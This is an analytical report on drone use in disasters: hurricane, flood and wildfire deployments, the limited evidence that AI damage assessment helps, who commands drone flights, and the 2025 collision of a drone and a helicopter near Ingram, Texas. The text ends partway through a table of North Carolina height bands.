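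The largest known deployment followed Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida's west coast on 28 September 2022. A team from ten government agencies, two universities and an insurance company flew for a week, starting the day after landfall. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) compares the deployment with those for earlier hurricanes.

| Hurricane | Flights | Missions |
|---|---|---|
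| Ian (2022) | 281 | 44 |
| Florence (2018) | at least 260 | at least 260 |
| Irma (2017) | 247 | at least 500 |
| Harvey (2017) | 112 | 56 |
| Michael (2018) | 80 | 26 |

Hurricane Ian ranks first only by number of flights, and the comparison is rough because teams define flights and missions differently. A long wildfire could also have involved more flights than Ian without anyone publishing the count. The Forest Service made more than 17,000 drone flights in 2024, or about 46 a day, compared with about 40 a day during the week after Ian.

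Of the 281 drone flights after Ian, 223 were for reconnaissance and rapid assessment of needs. Crews inspected bridges, looked for the worst-hit neighbourhoods and, from the second day, made maps. On 3 October they photographed the area around San Carlos Island from above to map boats that the storm had carried away, then flew drones low over the boats that searchers could not easily reach, to check for people aboard.

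Over the next two days, crews made 47 flights to search damaged buildings on Fort Myers Beach. The search commanders had asked for help because upper floors and interiors were slow and difficult to search. It was the first documented use of drones for interior searches during the response to a large disaster. One drone hit an obstacle indoors and the crew recovered it. Another lost power during a mapping flight, and both the drone and its data were lost. A software fault also tilted one drone's camera by about 45 degrees, which made the pictures from two mapping missions unusable.

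These records give a good account of what the crews did and what broke. They do not compare the interior searches with searches of similar buildings on foot, so they cannot show how much time the drones saved.

Two years later, Debby and Helene were the first disasters in which emergency managers used an AI model to assess building damage from drone pictures. The Texas A&M team's model, now called CLARKE, assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time. Emergency managers received fewer than 415 assessments because the researchers judged the results for the Dekle Beach map invalid and withheld them. The field crew had shrunk that map to send it over a weak connection.

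### The 2024 floods in Valencia

Flash floods hit the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. Over the following days, scientists from Spain's national research council (CSIC) made about twenty drone flights (CSIC, 2025). They worked with the local fire service and the military emergency unit.

The scientists used drones to locate dozens of vehicles swept away by the water, which helped crews remove them. They also used drones to identify polluting waste, measure harmful particles in the air and build three-dimensional models of bridges and industrial buildings. The particle readings helped guide protection for residents and cleaning crews. A camera alone could not have taken these readings, so the choice of sensor mattered as much as the choice of aircraft.

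Alejandro Román, the lead author of the scientists' study, named speed as an advantage of drones over satellites. CSIC gives no delivery times for either, and their jobs partly differed, since international satellite services mapped the extent of the flooding while the drones examined particular places within it. The number of vehicles found is the closest thing to a measured result in the account, but crews on the ground might have found many of them without the drones.

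### Wildfire

US fire agencies use drones routinely. The Forest Service made 734 drone flights in 2019 and more than 17,000 in 2024, an increase that shows supervisors keep asking for them. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) describes federal agencies using drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite planned burns. On 30 August 2026, for example, specialists launched one to look for hotspots at the Timber Fire near Big Sur, California.

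Fire can smoulder underground or in tree roots after the flames have passed. Firefighters traditionally walk across burnt ground in a line and feel for heat with their hands, which can take days. With a heat map from a drone, a supervisor can send them straight to the warm spots, which they still have to check. Ry Phipps, a Forest Service division supervisor, told Grist that this "saves a lot of time and risk for crews", but gave no figure for the hours saved.

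Drones with infrared cameras also let crews find the active edge of a fire at night and through smoke, according to the US Forest Service. Helicopter crews otherwise have to fly low and slowly over difficult ground. Dirk Giles, who runs the service's drone programme, considers this among their most dangerous work. A drone has no pilot on board to be killed in a crash, so using one improves safety if it replaces a crewed flight. The gain is much smaller if the helicopter goes out anyway.

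In planned burns, drones drop small plastic spheres that ignite the vegetation. Low snowpack in the Northern Rockies gave the US Forest Service a rare opportunity for such burns in early 2026, and it used drones in places hard to reach on foot. Drones helped the agency burn about 189,000 acres (76,000 hectares) in 2024, but this measured area does not show how many acres crews would have burned without them.

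Drones that put out fires have much less of a record. The Californian company Seneca makes drones about three metres wide that spray foam, which software aims using distance and wind speed. Seneca announced that the fire district in Aspen, Colorado, would begin using five of them in summer 2026, but in November *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones* (Zander, 2026) gave 2027 as the earliest date. San Bernardino County in California also plans to use five firefighting drones from 2027, according to *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* (Ryan, 2026).

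Seneca had so far used the aircraft only on planned burns, according to NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026). Their capacity is also uncertain. NPR says five aircraft can carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of finished foam. The company's announcement gives just over 50 gallons each, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, gives roughly 60, which is at most about 300 gallons for five. The accounts may describe different versions of the aircraft, but a fire chief needs to know which figure applies.

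Andy Fisher, Aspen's deputy fire chief, wants to use drones to reach remote lightning fires while they are still smouldering. The district's FAA waiver limits the drones to 200 feet (about 60 metres) and requires someone to keep them in sight. For a fire behind a ridge, an observer would have to climb the ridge or reach the far side, which could take up much of the time the drones are meant to save. Joe Stutler, a veteran incident commander, told NPR he would try them but said, "I haven't seen any results".

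### Why the benefit is hard to show

CLARKE is the best-documented case of AI used on drone pictures after disasters, but its developers, Manzini and colleagues, write that meaningful measures of its impact "have not yet been captured". They expected that running the model in the field could allow decisions at least a day earlier, because managers usually look at drone pictures a day or more after the flight. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, however, researchers ran the model remotely. The pictures took about a day to reach them, so that day was lost even though the computing took only 18 minutes.

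An exercise in May 2026 with 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri offered a better chance to measure the whole process. CLARKE took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each map. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that uploading took around an hour, but nobody recorded the exact time. It also reports that participants were satisfied and that this use of drones and AI is now "operationally normalized and accepted". These findings are evidence of adoption, but they don't show whether anyone made a better decision.

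Practitioners seem to care about that question more than accuracy scores. The developers trained 91 of them, and they mainly asked whether the results would fit into their existing work and speed up or improve decisions. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no. People who attend a training course and answer its survey are probably keener on the system than the average practitioner.

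Even with better records, a fair comparison would be hard to find. Managers send drones where they expect damage, so the photographed streets differ from the others before any help arrives. If those streets receive aid sooner, the reason may be the drone map or that people already knew they were badly hit.

AI assessment adds another layer of selection. In the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene, agencies planned the flights for their own purposes, and the researchers used whatever suitable pictures reached them. Manzini and colleagues call this use "opportunistic". Places got no AI assessment if they had no flight, the wrong kind of pictures, or pictures that arrived too late. Any difference between places with and without an assessment could therefore be partly due to how good their communications were.

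Most of the published evidence also comes from people who flew the drones, built the software or sold the aircraft. Some have openly reported their failures, including the lost drones and unusable maps during the response to Hurricane Ian, but participants still choose which results to count.

Agencies could get better evidence without withholding help. Phipps says demand for drones exceeds supply on wildfires. When a coordinator has two equally urgent requests for one drone, they could toss a coin, then record when each supervisor got an answer and what they did with it. Hotspot searches are even easier to study. After a drone has scanned a patch of burnt ground, a crew could check all of it by hand without seeing the heat map. Agencies could then compare how long each method took and which hotspots each missed.

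### When to decline a tool

A planner can turn down a flight, and an agency can turn down a purchase, for any of these reasons:

- Nobody can name a decision that the answer would change. If crews will search every house in the street anyway, a map of the damaged roofs matters only if it changes the order.
- The answer will arrive too late. The estimate has to include travel, flight, upload and checking, since the few minutes the AI takes may be the shortest part.
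- The conditions that make the job urgent also ground the aircraft. In March 2026, DroneXL pointed out that aircraft could not reach the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles for the first twelve hours, and judged that Seneca's drones would have been grounded too.
- The permission to fly rules out the intended job, as the line-of-sight rule may do for fires behind Aspen's ridges.
- The evidence comes from an easier task. Planned burns happen in weather that fire managers have chosen. An agency can also accept only part of a system: CLARKE's developers consider its building labels mature but its road labels unready for use.
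- The drone would get in the way of a more useful aircraft. Crews at Ian often had to stop for crewed aircraft, and a private drone hit a helicopter during the Texas floods.

These objections still apply when the district pays little. Private donors are covering Aspen's costs of about $2.5 million over five years, but firefighters still have to spend time on training and maintenance. The district could decide now what results would lead it to end the programme. For each fire in the first season, it could record whether the drones were allowed to launch, whether the wind was light enough for them to fly, and whether they arrived before the first engine. If they rarely arrived first, the district would have grounds to end the programme even if every flight had gone smoothly.

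## Settling who may send a drone and who commands it

Once a planner has found a use for a drone, the agencies have to settle who may request the flight, who approves it, who directs the pilot during the flight, who may order the drone to land, and who receives the pictures. One officer can do all of this at a house fire, but at a flood these roles may be split among five people with different employers. A pilot who gets the sheriff's permission and speaks to no one else could then take off without a nearby helicopter crew knowing.

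### The written rules for wildfires

US wildfire agencies have written rules on who may send a drone and who commands it. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) sets common standards for federal, state, tribal and local fire agencies, though each agency decides whether to adopt them. *Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (NWCG, 2024) even includes model radio calls for drone pilots. NWCG (2025) announced an updated edition in April 2025, so some details may have changed. *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations*, which the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) reissued in May 2026, still requires drone crews at fires to follow the NWCG document.

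Supervisors order a drone crew through dispatch, as they would any other crew. NIFC tells them to decide what data they need before they order. Separate standards for drone pilots, which NWCG (2025) issued in July 2025, also require the crew to find out which decision or action the flight will support. The order itself does not give the crew permission to take off.

Before launching a drone over a fire, the crew needs approval from the incident commander or a delegate. The flight must also be legal under FAA rules or a waiver. If an aerial supervisor is working above the fire, that person must clear the launch too. Even after the commander approves a flight to make a heat map, the crew may wait an hour because a tanker is dropping retardant in the same valley.

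During a flight, a supervisor on the ground, often the division supervisor or the manager of the drone crew, decides what the drone should look at, and the aerial supervisor decides where it may fly. If the division supervisor wants a view of the next ridge and the clearance does not cover it, the pilot has to ask for a new one. A pilot who cannot comply with a clearance may not launch.

The pilot's first radio call depends on who else is flying.

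| Situation | What the drone pilot does |
|---|---|
| An aerial supervisor is overhead | Gives call sign, location, mission and height, and asks for clearance |
| Other aircraft are present, but no aerial supervisor | Agrees directly with their pilots how to stay apart |
| No aircraft are present | Confirms this with dispatch and the incident commander, then announces the flight on the radio |
| An aircraft arrives during the flight | Answers its call, agrees how to stay apart, and brings the drone back until that is settled |

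Helicopter and aeroplane crews have had to get used to drone crews requesting clearance. HeliOps' *Beyond the Horizon* reports that the Forest Service includes drone pilots and aerial supervisors in each other's training, and that the supervisors are now used to these requests.

The aerial supervisor can order a drone down, and drones must give way to every crewed aircraft. The drone crew can also refuse a flight as unsafe. NIFC requires the supervisor to report the refusal to the air operations branch director. Before asking another crew, the supervisor must also tell it that the first one refused and why. This makes it harder for a supervisor to keep asking crews until one agrees.

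A pilot who has lost control of a drone cannot obey an order to land it. NWCG's procedure in that case is to warn everyone, clear the area and suspend flying there until the drone's battery or fuel must have run out. A small drone can therefore stop helicopters from dropping water, which is a good reason to let the aerial supervisor refuse a drone flight of little value.

After landing, the pilot delivers the pictures as agreed with whoever requested them, confirms that they have arrived, and asks whether they were useful. On 11 September 2001, the fire boat's report apparently reached nobody at the scene, and asking for confirmation might have revealed this.

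Wildfire agencies recognise four drone jobs: pilot, data specialist, manager and module leader. A typical crew with a small drone has a manager and a pilot, and sometimes a data specialist. If several crews work on one fire, a module leader can supervise them so that the division supervisor has fewer people to manage. The agencies also want these people to understand fires. A memo from NWCG's aviation committee proposed requiring drone pilots to have worked satisfactorily as firefighters first, and *Update to Unmanned Aircraft System, Manager (UASM) Position* (Woodwick, 2025) proposed crew-boss training for managers.

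These rules work among people who already share radios, dispatch centres and qualifications, but a flood can bring in game wardens, sheriff's deputies, soldiers and volunteers who share none of them.

### Kerr County, July 2025

The first temporary flight restriction over Kerr County, where the Texas floods killed the most people, named the county sheriff as the contact for access. Matthew Bridgefarmer, the drone supervisor at Texas Parks and Wildlife, told Magill that in a statewide emergency the FAA would normally work this out with the state's air operations centre. Officials had only hours to prepare for the flood, rather than the days they would have had before a hurricane.

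Naming the sheriff was within the rules. According to the FAA's *Operating Near Hurricane Recovery Efforts*, local authorities and police may request a restriction, and relief flights, including those by volunteers, may enter if they coordinate with emergency responders. The contact on the notice therefore decides, in effect, which relief flights may enter. If the sheriff's office admits a drone crew without telling the air operations centre, the centre may send a helicopter to the same bend in the river. The centre may also assign a crew whose name the sheriff's deputies do not recognise.

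Bridgefarmer called the arrangement "potentially challenging" and did not describe a flight that went wrong because of it. He said the agencies quickly resolved the difficulty, but did not say how long that took. The FAA later replaced the restriction with a smaller, less strict one and issued several more over the following weeks.

The air operations centre opened on the morning of the flood. A joint air-ground coordination team under it took requests from the emergency operations centre and matched them with aircraft already in the area. Bridgefarmer and Captain Aaron Fritch of the state police helped coordinate drones from state agencies, federal agencies and private groups. Texas had faced a similar problem during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when an Air National Guard officer saw that the organisations arriving to help did not normally coordinate with one another. He and his colleagues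 concluded they needed an improvised air support centre, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

A state drone crew sent to a county can still end up with more than one supervisor. According to TDEM (2025), the Texas Division of Emergency Management, a disaster district committee first tries to meet a local request with state resources in its own district, and forwards the request to the State Operations Center if those are insufficient or unsuitable. The committee's chair provides "guidance and control" for the state resources deployed in the district. The incident commander and the air-ground team will also expect to direct the crew, so the crew should ask for the name of its single supervisor when it checks in.

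### Building the roster and admitting a new team

To keep track of the drone crews, the coordinators built a roster of each organisation and its pilots. The roster included local volunteer fire departments as well as state agencies. The coordinators kept the pilots' credentials on file because the operations centre was working directly with the FAA.

A coordinator who has to find and redirect a crew in the middle of the day needs more than that. A useful roster would contain:

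- the organisation, with a supervisor who answers the phone
- each pilot's name, FAA certificate and any waiver, with its limits
- each drone's model, registration and the serial number it broadcasts
- the crew's assigned area, hours, radio channel and supervisor on the incident
- the person who receives its pictures.

A wildfire drone pilot carries an FAA licence, an agency pilot card, a card for the aircraft and an incident qualification card. The first three concern flying, while the fourth shows that the holder is qualified for a particular job on an incident.

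The serial number matters when detection equipment picks up a drone that nobody recognises. When this happened early in the Kerr County response, the air operations centre sent teams to find the pilots, who were private citizens unaware of the restriction. Nobody was arrested, and Bridgefarmer reported no further conflicts between private drones and emergency aircraft. With serial numbers on the roster, staff could rule out their own crews before sending anyone to look.

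A drone team that arrives but is not on the roster should report to the check-in point with its drones packed away. Staff there verify the pilots' credentials and the legal basis for the flight, then ask the operations section whether it has a job for the team. If it does, staff add the team to the roster with a supervisor, an area and a radio channel, and tell the contact named on the flight restriction. If the credentials are incomplete or no supervisor is free, staff turn the team down for now. A named person needs to tell the team this, or it may conclude that nobody is in charge and fly anyway.

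Wildfire agencies make most of these checks long before a fire. Under NIFC's standards, a state or local agency may fly its drones on a federally managed fire only if it has a cooperative agreement and a letter approving the aircraft and pilot. At the Department of the Interior, only two officials may sign these letters, and they may not delegate the task. These rules protect aircrews from unknown pilots, but a capable team without a letter may be unable to help when a fire starts. Texas could admit teams during the emergency, but it had to check them while people were still missing.

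A coordinator can also attach an outside team to one that already has a place in the response. In *Drone team lead explains joint aerial strategy during Texas flood response* (Sherman, 2025), a US Army captain describes how his drone unit worked with Czech emergency responders near Sisterdale on 19 July. The American crew flew long-range drones while the Czechs flew small ones using a headset view, and together they scouted dangerous ground ahead of the search crews. A visiting team paired this way can use its host's supervisor and radio channel, so the coordinator gains a second drone without having another crew to manage.

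Even a complete roster does not make flying safe. DroneXL (2025) reported that the drone that collided with a rescue helicopter near Kerrville on 7 July was an authorised search drone that had malfunctioned, although officials had first blamed an unauthorised civilian drone.

### Volunteers who arrive unasked

Many of the drone pilots in central Texas were volunteers. Magill (2025) describes a strong response from non-governmental groups, including Heal-Corp, a disaster-aid organisation that quickly sent emergency medical teams. Nearly a week after the flood, civilian pilot Jordy Marks was flying over the debris along the Guadalupe River to guide ground crews to places they had not yet reached. CBS News' *Drone pilot navigates chaos to aid rescue teams* calls him one of the few people authorised to fly there.

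Pilots like Marks can relieve tired crews in the second week of a search, when there is still a lot of riverbank to cover. But it takes the agencies time to check their papers, brief them, give them a radio and look at what they bring back. If they search without telling anyone, another crew may search the same place again, as happened with houses after Hurricane Helene. At a conference shortly before the Texas floods, Fritch complained that people flying on their own had interfered with the response to Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and did not know how to communicate or watch the airspace (Magill, 2025, *Drones in Disaster*).

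The accounts from Texas do not include the number of volunteer flights, what they found or how many hours staff spent managing them. How many extra pilots the search needed is also unclear. Officials at one point estimated that as many as 160 people were missing in Kerr County, but further investigation had reduced the number to three by 20 July. An agency that recruits volunteers based on an early estimate may have to supervise more of them than it can use.

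Registering volunteers before an emergency gets most of the paperwork done early and gives them time to seek permission for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Volunteer fire departments and non-profit search teams usually do not qualify as operators of public aircraft, so they cannot use the FAA's fast route to a waiver for these flights and must apply under the ordinary rules for small drones.

Several Texas bodies could handle such registration. The state's DRONERESPONDERS coordination group accepts members from non-governmental organisations as well as public agencies, according to C-UAS Hub's *AIRT announces DRONERESPONDERS Texas Public Safety Coordination Group*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Texas Prepares Public Safety Unmanned Emergency Response Standard* describes how a state training agency has worked with fire departments and experienced disaster pilots on a common standard for public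 safety drone teams. Volunteer organisations also sit on the council that meets at the State Operations Center in a major disaster, according to TDEM's *State Operations Center*, so they could vouch for their own teams.

Joint practice lets coordinators check things a pilot's certificate doesn't cover, such as whether the pilot answers the radio. A 2026 search and rescue exercise in Texas included helicopters and drone teams, with 22 aircraft from 13 agencies. A planner quoted in DVIDS's *The Texas Military Department Partners with Civilian Agencies for 2026 SAREX* (2026) wanted crews to be ready for "the next Kerrville". More than 300 people attended a state police event on drones and shared mapping software in December 2025, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Hosts Annual Drone Expo and Workshop* (2025). Fritch argues that ten agencies can bring ten kinds of drone if they all use the same software,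 because each can then see what the others have in the air.

A register goes out of date as pilots move away and certificates lapse. People who never signed up will still come, and some registered pilots will assume that registration entitles them to deploy. An agency can reduce these problems by renewing entries each year and stating plainly that registered teams stay at home until somebody calls them.

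### When the drone arrives before the commander

All these arrangements depend on somebody already being in command. In a drone as first responder programme, staff at the dispatch centre or police headquarters send the nearest drone to an emergency call, such as a fire, before crews arrive. The drone usually launches from a fixed dock on a roof and flies most of the way automatically while a pilot at a desk watches the route and the camera. St. Cloud in Florida has two docks, and police officers at headquarters fly the drones to fires as well as crime scenes, according to WFTV's *St. Cloud’s new drone program promises faster fire and crime response*.

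These programmes need an FAA waiver because the pilot cannot see the aircraft. Since April 2025, agencies have been able to request one by email using standard checklists, and the FAA approved several of the first applications within two or three days. The FAA says the faster process is for operators of public aircraft that also meet the legal definition of a public safety organisation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the list of waivers through a freedom of information request and counted more than 1,000 agencies with new waivers by February 2026. The FAA had issued 976 waivers in the previous seven years. A waiver allows an agency to start a programme, but many agencies on the list may not have started one.

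DroneXL (2026) reports that Chula Vista, the Californian city that launched the first programme in 2018, averages 97 seconds to respond to calls that the drone reaches first. This average leaves out every call where a patrol car arrived first, so it can't be fairly compared with the average for cars. The city closes about one call in five without sending an officer. EFF also points to an analysis of Chula Vista's flights which found that many were for minor matters such as loud music. A fast flight to a noise complaint is little evidence of how the drone would perform in a flood, when the dock may have no power and its network may be down.

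The video goes first to the pilot's screen. Software can then forward it to a tablet in a fire engine or police car if the officer has an account and a signal. The pilot can also describe the scene over the radio, which is often better for an officer who is driving. Some accredited fire departments already use the live picture to adjust their response, according to FireRescue1's *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption* (2026). For example, a dispatcher who sees flames on two floors could send more engines before the first one arrives.

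The agency that launched the drone directs it until the first qualified officer reaches the scene. Under the Incident Command System (ICS), that officer takes command, and authority over the drone's task should pass to them at that moment. The pilot could report by radio that the drone is overhead, what it can see and how many minutes of battery remain. The officer then assigns it a task or sends it back. The pilot remains responsible for flying safely and has to ask for clearance if an aerial supervisor arrives, because an FAA waiver does not reserve the airspace above the fire.

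The officer on the first engine to arrive is busy and may not want to take charge of a drone as well. One solution is a standing instruction that applies until the officer changes it. The drone circles the building, and the pilot calls the officer only about people at windows, fire spreading to the next house or danger to the crew. The officer stays in command without having to pay constant attention to the drone.

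The opposite danger arises at headquarters, where a police supervisor with a clear view of a burning building may start telling firefighters what to do without being able to feel the heat or hear the crew inside. Supervisors at headquarters should pass on what they see and leave the orders to the commander at the scene. In a city like St. Cloud, this also means that a police pilot takes tasks from a fire officer. Both departments should agree to that in writing before the first fire.

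The FAA does not settle who may send a drone or who commands it. It calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and applicants define their own way of operating. In Firehouse's *How DFR Changes Fireground Situational Awareness* (2026), one lesson Kyle Fekete draws from Louisville's programme is to write the policy before acquiring the aircraft. In July 2026, MTAS (2026) reported that a substantial number of Tennessee police agencies with drones still had no formal written policy for them.

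Shared control centres complicate the handover. Cities in California's Coachella Valley are joining a regional centre for dispatching drones, DroneLife reports, so a pilot there may not know the officer on the ground. A pilot may also have to answer to two commanders. The fast waiver is based on one pilot per drone, but in March 2026 the manufacturer Skydio announced that 12 agencies had permission to let one pilot operate up to four, according to DroneXL (2026). If two of those drones are at different incidents, somebody has to decide which commander's request comes first.

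### An authority chart for a two-agency flood

Suppose a river floods a county at night. The fire department runs the water rescue, while the sheriff's office, which owns a docked drone, evacuates streets. The two chiefs later form a unified command with one operations section chief. The two chiefs could agree on the following chart in advance.

| Decision | Before a commander arrives | Under unified command |
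|---|---|---|
| Request a flight | Dispatcher, or an officer on the way | Any division supervisor, through the operations section chief |
| Approve the mission | Sheriff's duty supervisor, under the written policy | Operations section chief, as the commanders' delegate |
| Clear the drone to fly | Pilot, after checking with dispatch and calling on the radio | Air tactical group supervisor or air boss |
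| Choose what it looks at | Duty supervisor, until the first officer takes over | The division supervisor who has the drone |
| Order it down | Duty supervisor; the pilot, for safety | Air boss, for traffic; operations section chief, for another priority; the pilot, for safety |
| Receive an urgent sighting | Dispatcher and the nearest crew, by radio | Division supervisor, by radio |
| Receive the full set of pictures | Sheriff's office, which keeps them for the planning section | Planning section, which confirms receipt |
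| Admit an outside drone team | Nobody; the team waits | Air boss checks the team; operations section chief gives it a job |
| Answer calls about a flight restriction | County dispatch centre | Air boss, or the state air operations centre once it opens |

Each box needs a name, a phone number and a deputy, and the planning section has to update them at every shift change. When the last row changes, somebody also has to ask the FAA to update the contact on the notice.

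The sheriff's office may want its drone back at night, perhaps for a shooting across town. Because it owns the drone, it should be able to recall it, but the duty supervisor should call the operations section chief first. Otherwise, a boat crew may keep working below the bridge, believing somebody is still watching the water upstream.

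## Keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart

On 7 July 2025, three days after the floods in Texas, a drone hit a helicopter there even though the drone crew had a supervisor, an approved mission and permission to fly. Both aircraft belonged to the official response.

### The collision near Ingram

At about 3:57 p.m. on July 7, 2025, a National Guard Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ingram with a DJI Mavic 3T, a small camera drone that the state police were using to map the flooded area. The collision destroyed the drone and substantially damaged the helicopter's tail rotor, which keeps the aircraft from spinning. The helicopter landed safely and nobody aboard was injured. Adam Report's *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025, near Ingram* (2025) reproduces this account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents and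 filed the collision as incident CEN25LA242.

The drone team had two pilots. One flew while the other listened to several radio channels and watched the sky. The emergency operations centre gave them mapping jobs, and after each one they landed the drone and moved to the next site. If they heard of other aircraft in their area, they lowered the drone to 50 feet (15 metres) and waited.

That afternoon they were steering the drone by hand to the starting point of a programmed grid flight. They had not seen another aircraft or heard a pilot announce a position. They suddenly lost contact with the drone, then saw the helicopter make an emergency landing.

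The drone pilot told investigators that the team had learned of the separation rule by word of mouth. Drones were to stay at or below 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and crewed aircraft were to stay at or above 400 feet (122 metres) unless they had a specific need to fly lower. The pilot did not mention any duty for helicopter crews to warn the drone teams before descending into the 200-foot gap.

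The Kerr County Lead's *Drone strikes helicopter carrying Kerrville city officials during flood recovery* reports that the helicopter was on a familiarisation flight before starting a systematic search. Its passengers were three Kerrville council members, the city manager and an assistant. The newspaper put the collision at 250 feet. If that is right, and means height above the ground, the helicopter was 150 feet below its normal minimum and the drone was 50 feet above its 200-foot maximum. However, the newspaper gave the limit for authorised drones as 150 feet. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but the rule was spoken, so there is no document to check.

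The drone crew could have exceeded the limit without noticing. A small drone's display usually shows its height above the take-off point, not above the ground below it. If a crew launches from a bluff 50 feet above a river and flies over the water with the display reading 200 feet, the drone is 250 feet above the water. The board's account does not give the drone's height or launch site, so this is only one possible explanation.

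### Where the accounts differ

On the day of the collision, the city of Kerrville blamed "a private drone illegally operating in restricted airspace" and called the collision "entirely preventable" (Phelps, *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter Causing Forced Landing*). The helicopter's pilot had told a council member that he thought the drone was a personal one, but did not know. The Kerr County Lead reported that two unauthorised drones then appeared near the damaged helicopter. Their presence must have made the city's explanation easy to believe.

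On 23 July, testimony to a joint hearing of the Texas legislature corrected the story. The Texas Tribune reported that the drone was an authorised search and rescue drone that "flew too high and stalled". The city posted a correction at the end of the month. The wrong version had stood for 16 days before the hearing, although the state police team had watched the helicopter come down. This delay also matters for accountability.

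*Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter*, a discussion thread on the aviation site AVweb, gives a third version, in which the drone was on an automated mapping flight and had begun to return home, and the helicopter was undamaged and went straight back to work.

| Source | What the drone was doing | Damage to the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB account, in Adam Report | Flying by hand to the start of a programmed grid | Substantial, to the tail rotor |
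| Legislative testimony, in The Texas Tribune | "Flew too high and stalled" | Not described, but it made an emergency landing |
| The Kerr County Lead | Flying without authorisation | Tail rotor damaged, replacement parts flown in |
| AVweb thread, *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter* | Returning home from an automated flight | None |

The NTSB account of the damage deserves the most weight because it cites an inspection by the helicopter's operator and agrees with the newspaper's report of replacement parts. The person on AVweb who denied any damage gave no source.

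The drone's last movements are less certain. The board's description comes from the drone pilot, who has an interest in the outcome. It includes no statement from the helicopter crew, no data from the drone and no probable cause. The board's account of a collision can also change. After a drone and a helicopter collided at Daytona Beach, Florida, in December 2023, Commercial UAV News found inaccuracies in the board's preliminary account, and the later report held both pilots at fault.

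The versions may be partly compatible. The team had planned an automated flight, even if it had not started the grid. The pilot's statement fits two possible sequences of events. The radio link may have failed before the collision, in which case the drone could have begun returning home without a command and climbed into the helicopter's path. Or the collision itself may have cut the link by destroying the drone, and the return function played no part.

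The witness's word "stalled" is also unclear, because a drone held up by four rotors cannot stall as an aeroplane's wing does. On a forum for drone owners, mavic3usa suggested in *Kerrville clarifies search and rescue drone caused military helicopter emergency landing* that the witness might have meant a drone that had lost its link and was hovering, or one that had reached a height limit in its software. This is a guess, as is DroneXL's suggestion that the drone was probably above 400 feet, which conflicts with the newspaper's figure of 250 feet.

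The flight log would be better evidence. When a private drone hit an Army Black Hawk off Staten Island, New York, in 2017, investigators had the drone's flight data except for a nine-second gap. sUAS News' *NTSB Aviation Incident Final Report Blackhawk DJI Phantom collision* (2017) reports that the NTSB concluded the drone was probably too far from its controller during the gap. A similar log from Ingram could show the drone's height and whether it was returning home.

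### Intruders and relief traffic

The city's first explanation was plausible because private drones do hit emergency aircraft. On 9 January 2025, one struck a Super Scooper, an aeroplane that scoops up water to drop on fires, while fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The drone made a hole in the wing and put the aeroplane out of service for several days. The drone's pilot admitted in a plea agreement that he had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire, and had lost sight of it after flying it about 2.5 kilometres. The FAA had already restricted the airspace.

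The drone pilot in the Staten Island collision had also deliberately flown out of sight in restricted airspace, and the board found that he did not fully know the rules. Publicity, fines and drone-detection equipment may deter pilots like him or help police find them. These measures would not have separated the two aircraft at Ingram, because both had permission to be there.

Relief aircraft can crowd the sky after a disaster. On 28 September 2024, the day after Hurricane Helene reached North Carolina, 30 aircraft nearly collided, according to an unnamed federal source quoted by Muntean in *Recovery efforts after Helene pose safety hazards after 30 near-midair flight collisions*. The number of near-collisions is unclear. Audacy's *Nearly 30 Hurricane Helene recovery aircraft almost collided in a single day* quotes a post in which Muntean wrote of 30, but 30 aircraft meeting in pairs would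 make only 15. A federal official confirmed the close calls to CBS News, though this could have been the same person. Neither account gives the distances between the aircraft or how many of them were drones.

The growth in air traffic is better supported. State officials reported that traffic over western North Carolina rose 300 per cent in a week, to four times the usual number of flights. NCDOT's *Hurricane Helene Workshop Highlights Collaborative Success, Resilience Plans* (2024), which followed a workshop with airport staff that November, reported increases at different airports of between 300 and 3,400 per cent, or up to 35 times their usual traffic. Many airports in the disaster area had no control tower.

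Officials introduced several measures in the first week, which NCDOT's *Coordinated Aviation Relief Efforts Ensure Safe Operations in Post-Helene Western North Carolina* (2024) describes:

- Pilots had to phone ahead for a landing and unloading time at certain airports, including Asheville and Rutherford County.
- Army flight corridors kept military and civilian aircraft apart.
- Search teams used short flight restrictions over small areas where several helicopters were working.
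- Temporary control towers opened at busy regional airports.

The FAA could also warn pilots about congestion without closing the airspace. Flying Magazine's *Western North Carolina Air Traffic Up 300 Percent After Hurricane Helene* describes an "airspace coordination area", an advisory that alerted pilots to military relief flights. Asheville's airport went further and turned away private aircraft that were not on relief flights. PolitiFact reports that the FAA posted a notice on 1 October warning drone pilots about collisions because more drones were flying in the region.

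On 5 October, NCDOT announced that the measures had reduced incidents. There had been two short runway closures early in the response and no major incidents since. This is encouraging, but the state was judging its own work after about a week, and officials did not publish a second count of near-collisions. The measures also mainly helped aircraft travelling to and from airports. A drone crew photographing a landslide is more likely to meet a helicopter that has left the corridor and is descending.

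Manzini and colleagues report that a flight restriction on 30 September 2022, after Hurricane Ian, only partly solved this problem for drone crews. They encourage other drone teams to record each encounter. With those records, coordinators could count encounters without relying on an anonymous official.

### Working through North Carolina's height bands

North Carolina has a written plan for keeping aircraft apart, including drones. It assigns each kind of flight a range of heights above the ground. NCEM, the state's emergency management agency, has used the plan to brief arriving crews during several hurricanes.

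| Height above ground | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Surface to just below 400 feet | State transport department drones, within the pilot's sight |
| Surface to just below 500 feet | Helicopters searching, hoisting people or carrying slung loads |
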